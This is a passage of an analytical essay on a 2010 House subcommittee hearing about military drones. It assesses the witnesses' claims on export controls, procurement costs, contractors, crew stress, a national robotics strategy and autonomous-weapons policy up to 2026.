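Tierney read this line aloud in his opening remarks and credited it to Singer, the subcommittee's first witness. *Defending Against Drones* attributes it to "one robotics expert," who told Singer that a few amateurs could do it for less than $50,000. Tierney's remarks therefore put an anonymous guess into the congressional record as Singer's own published judgment. Singer didn't name the expert or explain how the sum was reached, and he left the claim out of both versions of his testimony.

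Whether it was a good guess depends on what "shut down" means. The same article cites an Air Force study that described crop-dusting drones as "an ideal platform" for radioactive, chemical or biological weapons. But the hard part for a terrorist would be getting such a weapon. Small drones also carry very little, and larger ones are easier to detect and shoot down.

Frightening people into closing something is much easier. In December 2018, reports of drones over Gatwick, near London, closed the airport for more than 20 hours by The War Zone's count. Police never identified anyone responsible, and some people doubt that there was a drone at all, which if anything suggests that such disruption takes even less effort. But airports close for safety reasons that don't apply to the whole of Manhattan.

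### How the export rules worked

Michael Fagan, who spoke for the drone industry, complained that the existing export controls were complicated and that licences took too long, which he said slowed the industry's growth. Tierney asked him whether anyone could draw a line between drones that were safe to sell abroad and drones that were not. Fagan called it a difficult line. He said he didn't oppose the controls but wanted them to be simple and quick, and he agreed that administering them badly could put advanced systems in the hands of people who would use them against the United States.

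John Jackson of the Naval War College then gave an example of why the line is hard to draw. The ScanEagle, which helped rescue an American ship's captain from Somali pirates in 2009, began as a drone for finding tuna.

Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, explained the system later that afternoon. According to Wolf (2010), his written testimony, its centre was the Missile Technology Control Regime, which dates from 1987 and had 34 member countries in 2010. It is an arrangement and not a treaty. The members agree on a list of goods and each one enforces it through its own laws. They treat drones in two main ways, depending on range and payload:

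- If a drone can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, there is a "strong presumption" that a member will refuse to export it.
- If it can fly 300 kilometres but carries less, members decide case by case. They added these lighter drones in 1994, and they treat many engines, guidance systems and other parts the same way.

A second arrangement, named after the Dutch town of Wassenaar, covers conventional arms and related civilian goods. Those goods include civilian drones that can navigate by themselves or that an operator can fly out of sight. In the United States, the State Department licensed exports of all military drones and the largest civilian ones, and Wolf's department licensed exports of the other civilian drones on the lists.

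The "catch-all" rules covered goods on neither list. An exporter needed a licence for any item if he knew, or the government told him, that it was going into a missile, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. "Missile" included drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more. Other rules barred sales of almost anything to certain named companies and to people on the government's terrorism lists. Wolf told Tierney that an exporter would need permission to send even a coffee cup to a barred buyer for work on a drone, and that Singer and the others had failed to take this into account.

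But Wolf was answering a slightly different question. Singer doubted that anyone could stop drones from spreading, and Wolf replied that American law forbade Americans to help the wrong people, which could be true even if Singer was right. The catch-all rules depend on what the seller knows, and buyers can lie. In one of Wolf's own cases, a Dutch company got American goods, including video recorders for drones, for customers in Iran by giving the sellers false certificates about who would use them. The orders ran from 2005 to 2007, and the guilty pleas came in 2009. Another case involved turbine engines made for model airplanes, which investigators said were also bound for Iran. Wolf offered these cases as evidence of vigorous enforcement, but they are also evidence that useful drone parts were getting through.

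The rules also fit Singer's examples poorly. Hill's 5-kilogram model flew about ten times the regime's 300-kilometre threshold, while the burglars' helicopter could barely have crossed a neighbourhood. GAO had warned in 2004 that a gap in the catch-all rule let individuals in most countries legally buy unlisted American goods, without government review, to help make a drone or cruise missile. Wolf's 2010 description suggests that the department had since widened the rule to cover nearly anyone in most countries, though a terrorism list still stops only people already named on it.

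According to the transcript from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, Tierney raised a bigger gap in the controls. He asked Wolf which countries belonged to the missile regime, and established that Iran, China and Pakistan did not. Wolf said that the United States had a complete embargo on Iran and four other countries, and that it required a licence even for ordinary electronics if the exporter had reason to believe they were going to the Chinese military. Tierney replied that none of this stopped China from selling its own technology to whomever it liked. At the end of the hearing, Wolf added that Washington could impose sanctions on foreign companies that made such sales, which was a fair answer, although sanctions punish a sale only after it has happened.

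GAO found that the United States had proposed significant changes to the regime's treatment of drones since 2005, but that members had not reached a consensus on them. It also found that the Wassenaar Arrangement left out some technologies that drones commonly use. American diplomats also worked on the issue privately, sending about 70 cables on drone technology between 2005 and 2011, most of them about a few countries of concern.

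The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, later took a position between Singer's and Wolf's. It judged that basic drones had already spread too widely to stop, but that the United States could still slow the spread of stealth, protected communications and advanced autonomy (CNAS 2017). This seems right, and Singer's comparison with computers obscures the distinction. Governments restrict the most advanced chips even though they can't keep laptops from anybody.

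American policy has moved in Fagan's direction since then. A new export policy in 2015 set conditions for selling military drones. In 2020 the Trump administration began treating slower large drones as if they belonged to the regime's more lenient category, and in September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review sales of large drones much as it reviews sales of crewed aircraft. One reason was that customers Washington refused were buying from China. Membership in the regime would not have prevented every sale, however. Turkey is a member, and it has still been able to sell its armed Bayraktar TB2 to more than 30 countries because the drone carries far less than 500 kilograms.

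### If control fails

In his written statement, Singer ends the section on the "open source" revolution by asking for "new legal regimes to determine who should have access to such dangerous technologies". A few lines earlier, he calls it inevitable that the wrong people will get them. These claims partly contradict each other, because if drones are as hard to control as computers, a law on who may have them will mostly affect law-abiding people.

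His other comparison, with cars, suggests a way to regulate drones. Governments don't try to stop cars from spreading, but they register them, license the drivers and punish dangerous driving. Rules of this kind don't stop a determined terrorist, but they make careless and petty misuse rarer and help police tell an odd flight from a normal one. Since 2015, the United States has required owners to register all but the lightest drones, and most registered drones must now broadcast an identifying signal in flight. Singer himself proposed nothing so specific. He came closest when he asked, half joking, whether the Second Amendment covered his right to bear "(robotic) arms".

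His call for wider threat planning follows much more naturally from his pessimism, because a country that can't prevent a danger should prepare for it. *Defending Against Drones* is more useful here than the testimony. Singer wrote that heat-seeking missiles would struggle against small battery-powered engines, which stay cool, and that a Patriot missile could shoot a drone down but cost $3 million. He also wrote that Israeli F-16s had stalled while trying to fly slowly enough to shoot down Hezbollah's drones. They did shoot drones down at least twice in 2006, though one pilot had to get close enough to see his target. Armies have complained ever since about the cost of using expensive missiles against cheap drones.

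Scientific American's *The Drone Threat to National Security* describes the same problem inside a city. A drone that fits in a backpack can take off from any park and fly over the fences and guards around a building. The US Army later conceded in a manual on drone defence that no single solution would work against every type of drone.

Federal law was also an obstacle, because drones count as aircraft and destroying an aircraft is a crime. For years, most American police could do little about a hostile drone except look for the pilot. In 2018, Congress gave the Justice Department and Homeland Security the power to disable threatening drones. In December 2025, more than 15 years after Singer had asked for planning, it extended that power to state and local police with the right training. In The Cipher Brief's interview *The Advance of Deadly Drone Technology*, Singer compared the American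 response to drones with the response to roadside bombs in Iraq. In both cases, he said, years of clear warning were followed by surprise and improvisation.

### Police drones and the Supreme Court

Singer mentioned border agents and the Miami-Dade police mostly to show how many kinds of people wanted drones. The Federal Aviation Administration was considering how far to open the airspace to drones, and Fagan wanted it to move faster. He said manufacturers needed somewhere to test their aircraft and universities needed somewhere to teach. He expected police, farmers and fishing fleets to be customers. Singer also considered open airspace crucial to the field, so the two men agreed more than their tones suggested.

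The federal judge who had told Singer to expect a Supreme Court case was thinking of probable cause as well as privacy. The Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. But in the 1980s the Court had ruled that police needed no warrant to look into a fenced garden from a plane at 1,000 feet, or into a greenhouse from a helicopter at 400. Drones can fly lower, stay longer and cost far less, so police could use them to watch many more people, and it was reasonable to expect the Court to reconsider those rulings.

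By the end of 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court had not ruled on a search by drone. It had limited other kinds of tracking, and in 2018 it required a warrant for long-term records of where a person's phone had been. The Michigan Supreme Court decided a drone case in 2024. A township had hired a drone operator to photograph a couple's land without a warrant because it suspected them of keeping junk cars there. The court ruled that the township could use the pictures in a civil zoning dispute even if taking them had been illegal, so it did not decide whether the flight was a search.

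## What did Singer want done about buying, building and limiting military robots?

Singer's written statement has no list of recommendations. In it he favoured wider threat planning and legal limits on access, and he evidently wanted a debate in Congress, but he mostly left readers to infer his other views. He made his firmest proposals about the robots themselves later that afternoon, when he answered questions from Tierney and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat.

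### Many designs and large numbers

In his written testimony, Singer asked how the Pentagon could avoid "over-priced, over-engineered, unwieldy systems" and keep competition alive in a young industry. At the hearing, Foster asked whether an expensive new tanker aircraft would suit an air force made up mostly of drones. According to the transcript from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, Singer replied that countries that adopt a technology first often fall behind because they commit too early to one model, and gave the British and the aircraft carrier as an example. He urged the United States to keep experimenting and to make sure that one or two companies did not end up controlling the market, but he named no programme to cut and no purchasing rule to change.

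The British example only partly fits, because rivalry between services did at least as much harm as an early choice of design. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918 and had fallen behind the United States and Japan by 1939. Historians usually put much of the blame on the Royal Air Force, which controlled the navy's aircraft for most of that time and gave them a low priority.

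Foster then said he feared that the United States would one day have to defend Taiwan with aircraft carriers, that mass-produced Chinese drones would come at them, and that it would be "game over". He asked whether anyone ran war games between crewed and unmanned fleets of equal cost. (Barrett had just guessed that a crewed aircraft cost close to ten times as much as a comparable drone.) Singer said that, judging by press reports, such games were starting, and that the real issue was quantity versus quality. He saw unmanned systems heading the same way as the Joint Strike Fighter, the DD(X) destroyer and Future Combat Systems, a family of Army vehicles and robots that the Pentagon had cancelled in 2009. Such weapons, he said, become "too big to fail" and so expensive that the military can buy only a few and must then fit its tactics to that number.

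Singer implied, through a warning, that he wanted drones cheap enough to buy in large numbers, but he never suggested a price or a quantity. The Pentagon's plans gave him some reason to worry. Sullivan, the GAO auditor on the second panel, listed nearly $25 billion of planned spending on eight types of drone from 2010 through 2015. About 70% of it was for two airframes, the Reaper and the Global Hawk. The Global Hawk was a 16-ton surveillance drone that the Air Force and the Navy were buying in separate versions.

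### The auditors and the Pentagon

Sullivan's team had examined ten programmes, eight for aircraft and two for the sensors they carry. Estimated development costs had risen by more than $3 billion, or 37%. Four programmes had kept their costs roughly level or reduced them, while the other six had overrun by 60% to 264%. The average cost of each item bought had gone up 12%, and four programmes were at least a year late.

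Sullivan mostly blamed the services for starting development before they had decided what they wanted or had technology that worked. The Air Force began the Global Hawk programme in 2001, planning to add new equipment step by step. Within a year it switched to a larger, unproven airframe that would do several jobs at once, and development costs nearly tripled. This is close to what Singer meant by gold-plating, and it supports his view better than any evidence he offered.

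The Army and the Air Force had also paid for some of the same work twice. The same company builds the Air Force's Predator and the Army's variant of it, the Sky Warrior, but the Army set up its own programme office and spent more than half a billion dollars on development. Sullivan told Flake that the Army and the Navy could basically have bought the same unmanned helicopter, the Fire Scout. They ran separate programmes because the Army wanted a data link that would work with Future Combat Systems. By the time of the hearing, the Army had cancelled its Fire Scout too. The Marine Corps had avoided this duplication by buying the Army's Shadow drone.

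Tierney asked Dyke Weatherington, who oversaw drone purchases at the Pentagon, why the Army and the Air Force had ignored a directive to work together. Weatherington replied that the Army needed an aircraft that could relay communications, which the Air Force did not require. The Predator's maker had won the Army's open competition, and the Army "took a good Air Force design and made it better". When Tierney asked whether the better version would also have suited the Air Force, Weatherington did not answer directly. He said that events had more or less overtaken the question, since the Air Force was replacing the Predator with the Reaper. Tierney then complained of "too many cooks in the kitchen" and asked why nobody stood up to the services. Weatherington said the Pentagon was doing a very good job of this, but Sullivan said that GAO did not see it happening.

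The Pentagon made a better case in its written testimony. Weatherington (2010), in *Acquisition of Department of Defense Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, reported that the Pentagon had accepted four of GAO's five recommendations and partly accepted the fifth. The two services had also agreed to buy the same camera for the Predator and the Sky Warrior, and expected to have the full version in use by 2014.

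Singer and Sullivan both disliked waste, but Singer wanted more experiments and more competitors, while Sullivan wanted the services to share designs and parts. Weatherington's account of the Raven suggests a way to do both. After September 2001 the services bought at least five kinds of small hand-launched drone, learned which they liked, and eventually all bought the Raven B through a single contract. The military can afford to try five designs for a small drone, but not five that each need half a billion dollars of development. For large drones, Sullivan recommended "open systems", designs with standard connections that let a service replace a camera or radio without replacing the aircraft. Companies can then keep competing to make the parts after the military has chosen an airframe.

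### Contractors, video feeds and crews

In his written statement, Singer said that 75% of the maintenance and weapons loading for the Predator was outsourced, and that the contractors included Blackwater, the security company notorious for its conduct in Iraq. In his spoken testimony, he gave the same figure but mentioned only maintenance. He cited no source either time.

When Tierney asked which jobs the government should keep for itself, Singer described a sergeant-level mechanic with 12 years of service whom an Air Force officer had pointed out to him. If contractors maintain the drones, Singer said, the Air Force will have nobody with that much experience on drones 12 years from now, and it will be left with a "hollow capability". He clearly wanted people in uniform to do more of the work, but he did not say how much or by when. He also did not discuss how outsourcing had helped the Air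 Force, which could hardly have expanded its drone fleet so fast if it had first had to train all the mechanics.

Loading weapons also raises a legal problem. The Red Cross, in guidance Anderson mentioned at the hearing, treats loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack as taking part in the fighting, so a civilian contractor who does it may become a lawful target.

Singer asked how to stop insurgents from tapping into American drones' communications, as they had done in Iraq with $30 software. The software, normally used to capture satellite downloads, let them watch the drones' video but not steer the aircraft. Weatherington told Flake that when the Air Force began buying Predators in 1994, no encrypted military data link was small enough to fit, so it bought a commercial one and accepted the risk. He said the Pentagon was now changing to a common digital link with full encryption. The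 decision was reasonable in 1994, but leaving the video unencrypted for another 15 years is much harder to excuse. Since the Pentagon was already working on a fix, Singer might have done better to ask why it was taking so long.

He also asked for better support for remote crews, and for career prospects good enough to keep ambitious officers in the field. Tierney said that drone pilots were already showing at least as much stress as other pilots. In a 2013 study of Air Force medical records, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber found that drone pilots and other pilots had similar rates of mental health diagnoses after adjusting for differences such as age and earlier problems. Medical records may understate the problem, because pilots can lose the right to fly if they are diagnosed. In Air Force surveys from the same period, crews complained more about long shifts, rotating hours and too few colleagues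 than about killing people on a screen. If the surveys were right, part of the stress came from the "give me more" attitude that Singer had criticized. Weatherington told the subcommittee that the Air Force could keep 65 Predator and Reaper patrols in the air by 2013. In 2015 the Air Force decided to cut back to 60 because its crews were worn out.

### Were drones useful only against weak enemies?

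Singer assumed that unmanned systems would matter in a war with a country like China, but many officers doubted it. General Mike Hostage, who was in charge of the Air Force's combat aircraft, said in 2013 that Predators and Reapers were "useless in a contested environment". They are slow, they can't dodge a missile, and they depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam. On this view, drones were a niche tool for hunting people who had no air defences, and a large fleet would be a poor investment.

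Hostage was right about the aircraft he was discussing. Iran shot down a Navy Global Hawk in 2019. In the spring of 2025 the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, shot down seven Reapers, together worth more than $200 million, in under six weeks. Even a militia can therefore make the air too dangerous for these aircraft. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 did well in the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but much less well once the Russians had organized their air defences.

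But the same war is evidence against the wider claim that drones are a niche tool. Both armies fly small explosive drones that cost a few hundred dollars each. Ukraine makes millions of drones a year, and by most estimates drones cause the majority of casualties at the front. The defender shoots down or jams a large share of them, but these losses hardly matter because more drones are coming. Singer's preference for large numbers over a few excellent machines looks well justified here.

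Foster's scenario is harder to judge. Most of the cheap drones in Ukraine fly 10 or 20 kilometres, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest and American carriers would probably stay well beyond it. A drone that can fly that far and find a moving ship costs much more. American warships in the Red Sea shot down Houthi drones for more than a year without being hit, although they often used missiles that cost far more than the drones, so "game over" seems too strong. But China could launch many more drones at once than the Houthis, and Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with unmanned boats.

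The Pentagon now largely accepts the argument for numbers. In 2023 it announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap unmanned systems within two years, citing China as the reason. By the deadline it had only hundreds. Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026) puts the Pentagon's request at $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026 and $53.6 billion for autonomous systems and drones in 2027. Weatherington's whole drone budget for 2010 was $4.2 billion. That much money could buy very large numbers of systems or another generation of gold-plated aircraft.

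### A national robotics strategy

In both versions of his statement, Singer asked why the United States lacked a "national robotics strategy". He first explained what he meant when Foster asked for his ideas "besides just dumping a bunch of money into it". Foster mentioned FIRST, a robot-building contest for school pupils. Singer wouldn't pick a favourite contest, but he wanted such competitions to reach more young people, beyond "isolated islands of excellence". He also suggested more graduate scholarships, and special zones where government and companies would work together, modelled on Silicon Valley or North Carolina's Research Triangle. He was less firm about what the strategy should contain than about the need for one. He put several of these ideas as questions, and he didn't say which agency would be in charge or what any of it would cost.

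He also thought the United States could learn from South Korea, but didn't say what. A 2008 South Korean law requires the government to draw up a robotics plan every five years. The country now has more than 1,000 industrial robots for every 10,000 factory workers, the most in the world and over three times the American figure. The law can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea's economy depends heavily on cars and electronics, the two industries that buy the most robots worldwide.

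To show that America was slipping, Singer wrote that slightly fewer students were graduating in engineering or information technology than in 1986, while degrees in "parks, recreation, leisure and fitness studies" had risen by more than 500%. Federal education statistics roughly match both claims. American colleges awarded about 139,000 bachelor's degrees in engineering and computing in 1986 and about 123,000 in 2009, while degrees in parks and fitness rose from about 4,600 to nearly 32,000.

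But Singer's starting year, 1986, was close to the peak of a boom in computing degrees. If he had started from 1991, he would have found an increase of about 17%. His comparison with fitness studies is mostly a joke, since there is no reason to think those students would otherwise have become engineers. By the early 2020s, engineering and computing degrees totaled well over 200,000 a year and the United States still had no robotics strategy, so a shortage of graduates can't have been the whole problem.

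Parts of his list came about. In 2011 the Obama administration started the National Robotics Initiative, which paid for university research, and in 2017 the Pentagon worked with companies and universities to set up a robotics manufacturing institute in Pittsburgh. Neither was a government-wide plan. In a September 2026 Robohub article, Ellen Rumley and Allison Okamura describe American researchers and companies as still looking for a "cohesive national robotics strategy". They argue that military money pays for early research and specialized weapons but does not help companies produce ordinary robots on a large scale.

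According to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Senator calls for national commission on robotics* (2026), Republican senators Dave McCormick and Todd Young and Democratic senators John Hickenlooper and Martin Heinrich introduced the National Commission on Robotics Act. The bill, S. 4686, dates from 4 June 2026. Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan robotics bill to develop U.S. leadership strategy* (2026) reports that the commission would assess how competitive the United States is in robotics and recommend policies to Congress. If passed, the bill would produce advice about a strategy, not the strategy Singer asked for in 2010.

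A private commission has been quicker. The National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing, which belongs to a think tank called the Special Competitive Studies Project, released a preliminary report on 13 October 2026. *SCSP National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing Releases Preliminary Report* (2026) gives the commission's verdict in its headline, that America leads in robotics innovation but "is not on track to lead in physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines. Singer had the same worry when he compared the United States with Commodore.

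Two weeks later, on 28 October, President Trump signed a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (The White House, 2026). *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (Stan, 2026) reports that it followed a Commerce Department investigation of more than a year. The White House said the country imports most types of robot and industrial machinery, which it needs to build aircraft, ships and munitions. The proclamation imposes no tariffs for now. It orders officials to negotiate with trading partners and report back within 180 days, by late April 2027, and tariffs or quotas may follow.

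In 2010, Singer asked what it meant for American soldiers to have hardware with "Made in China" on the back, a worry the White House shares. But tariffs are a doubtful remedy. American factories installed almost 38,500 industrial robots in 2025, according to Stan, and a tariff would make the next ones more expensive for the manufacturers it is supposed to help.

### A code of ethics and autonomous weapons

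Singer told Foster that a robotics strategy also had to deal with what the machines would do outside the laboratory. He said that young roboticists, unlike young medical scientists, have no code of ethics to consult. He wanted the strategy to include a debate on ethics, in which roboticists would discuss which research they should refuse to do. He raised arms control only as a question, asking whether it should apply to autonomy, and compared the moment with the early days of the landmine treaty. His written statement included neither idea.

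Singer slightly overstated the gap in professional codes, because the main societies for engineers and computer scientists already had general ones. A code for roboticists would also be weaker than one for doctors, who can lose their licence for breaking the rules, because nobody needs a licence to build a robot. It could still give an engineer a reason to refuse a job. In 2022 Boston Dynamics, whose four-legged BigDog was in Tierney's opening video, and five other robot makers made a similar promise not to arm their general-purpose machines, though they can't do much to stop buyers from adding weapons later.

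An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. Jackson said this particularly worried the officers in his Naval War College course, who feared that someone might program robots to kill with no person taking part in the decision. He said they were otherwise keen to use unmanned systems and "don't fear the future".

Barrett gave the subcommittee a much more definite plan than Singer did. He thought autonomous weapons could react faster than people, need fewer staff, and hunt moving targets in places where an enemy kept American forces out. But he doubted that they could tell a fighter from a bystander or a surrendering soldier, or weigh harm to civilians properly, and he didn't know who would be responsible for their mistakes. He therefore proposed using them first for intelligence missions and later for strikes. The first strikes should use non-lethal weapons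 in areas with only combatants, and the machines should request permission and let a person override them. He allowed one possible exception, for weapons that hunt submarines, because they would only have to distinguish friends, enemies "and perhaps whales".

The plan is sensible, but its safeguards remove some of the benefits that Barrett described. A weapon that has to wait for permission loses much of its advantage in speed, and nobody can override a weapon whose radio link the enemy has jammed. Jamming in Ukraine has pushed both sides towards drones that can finish an attack on their own after an operator picks the target. Both sides have turned to these lethal uses of autonomy without waiting for non-lethal ones to come first.

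Tierney asked the panel whether anyone was negotiating a treaty on unmanned systems. Anderson, who had led Human Rights Watch's work on landmines in the early 1990s, could name only expert manuals, including one on air warfare whose commentary he said had stunned the Pentagon. In 2013 he and Matthew Waxman, another law professor, argued that a ban on autonomous weapons would not work, partly because weapons would become autonomous gradually. Landmines are also easier to ban. An inspector can recognize a mine, but a drone that needs permission to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn the first into the second. Even so, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

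American policy has allowed autonomous weapons under certain conditions. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The first version resembled Barrett's plan in one respect, because it let the services use autonomous systems for non-lethal attacks on equipment but required senior officials to approve most lethal uses. Congress may now write some limits into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in the Arms Control Association's July 2026 issue, reports that a Senate committee has approved such rules, though a committee vote is only an early step.

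Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a 1980 convention on conventional arms. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The United States and Russia have resisted new binding rules. The negotiators' latest deadline for recommendations was a November 2026 conference, and no treaty on autonomous weapons was in force by then.
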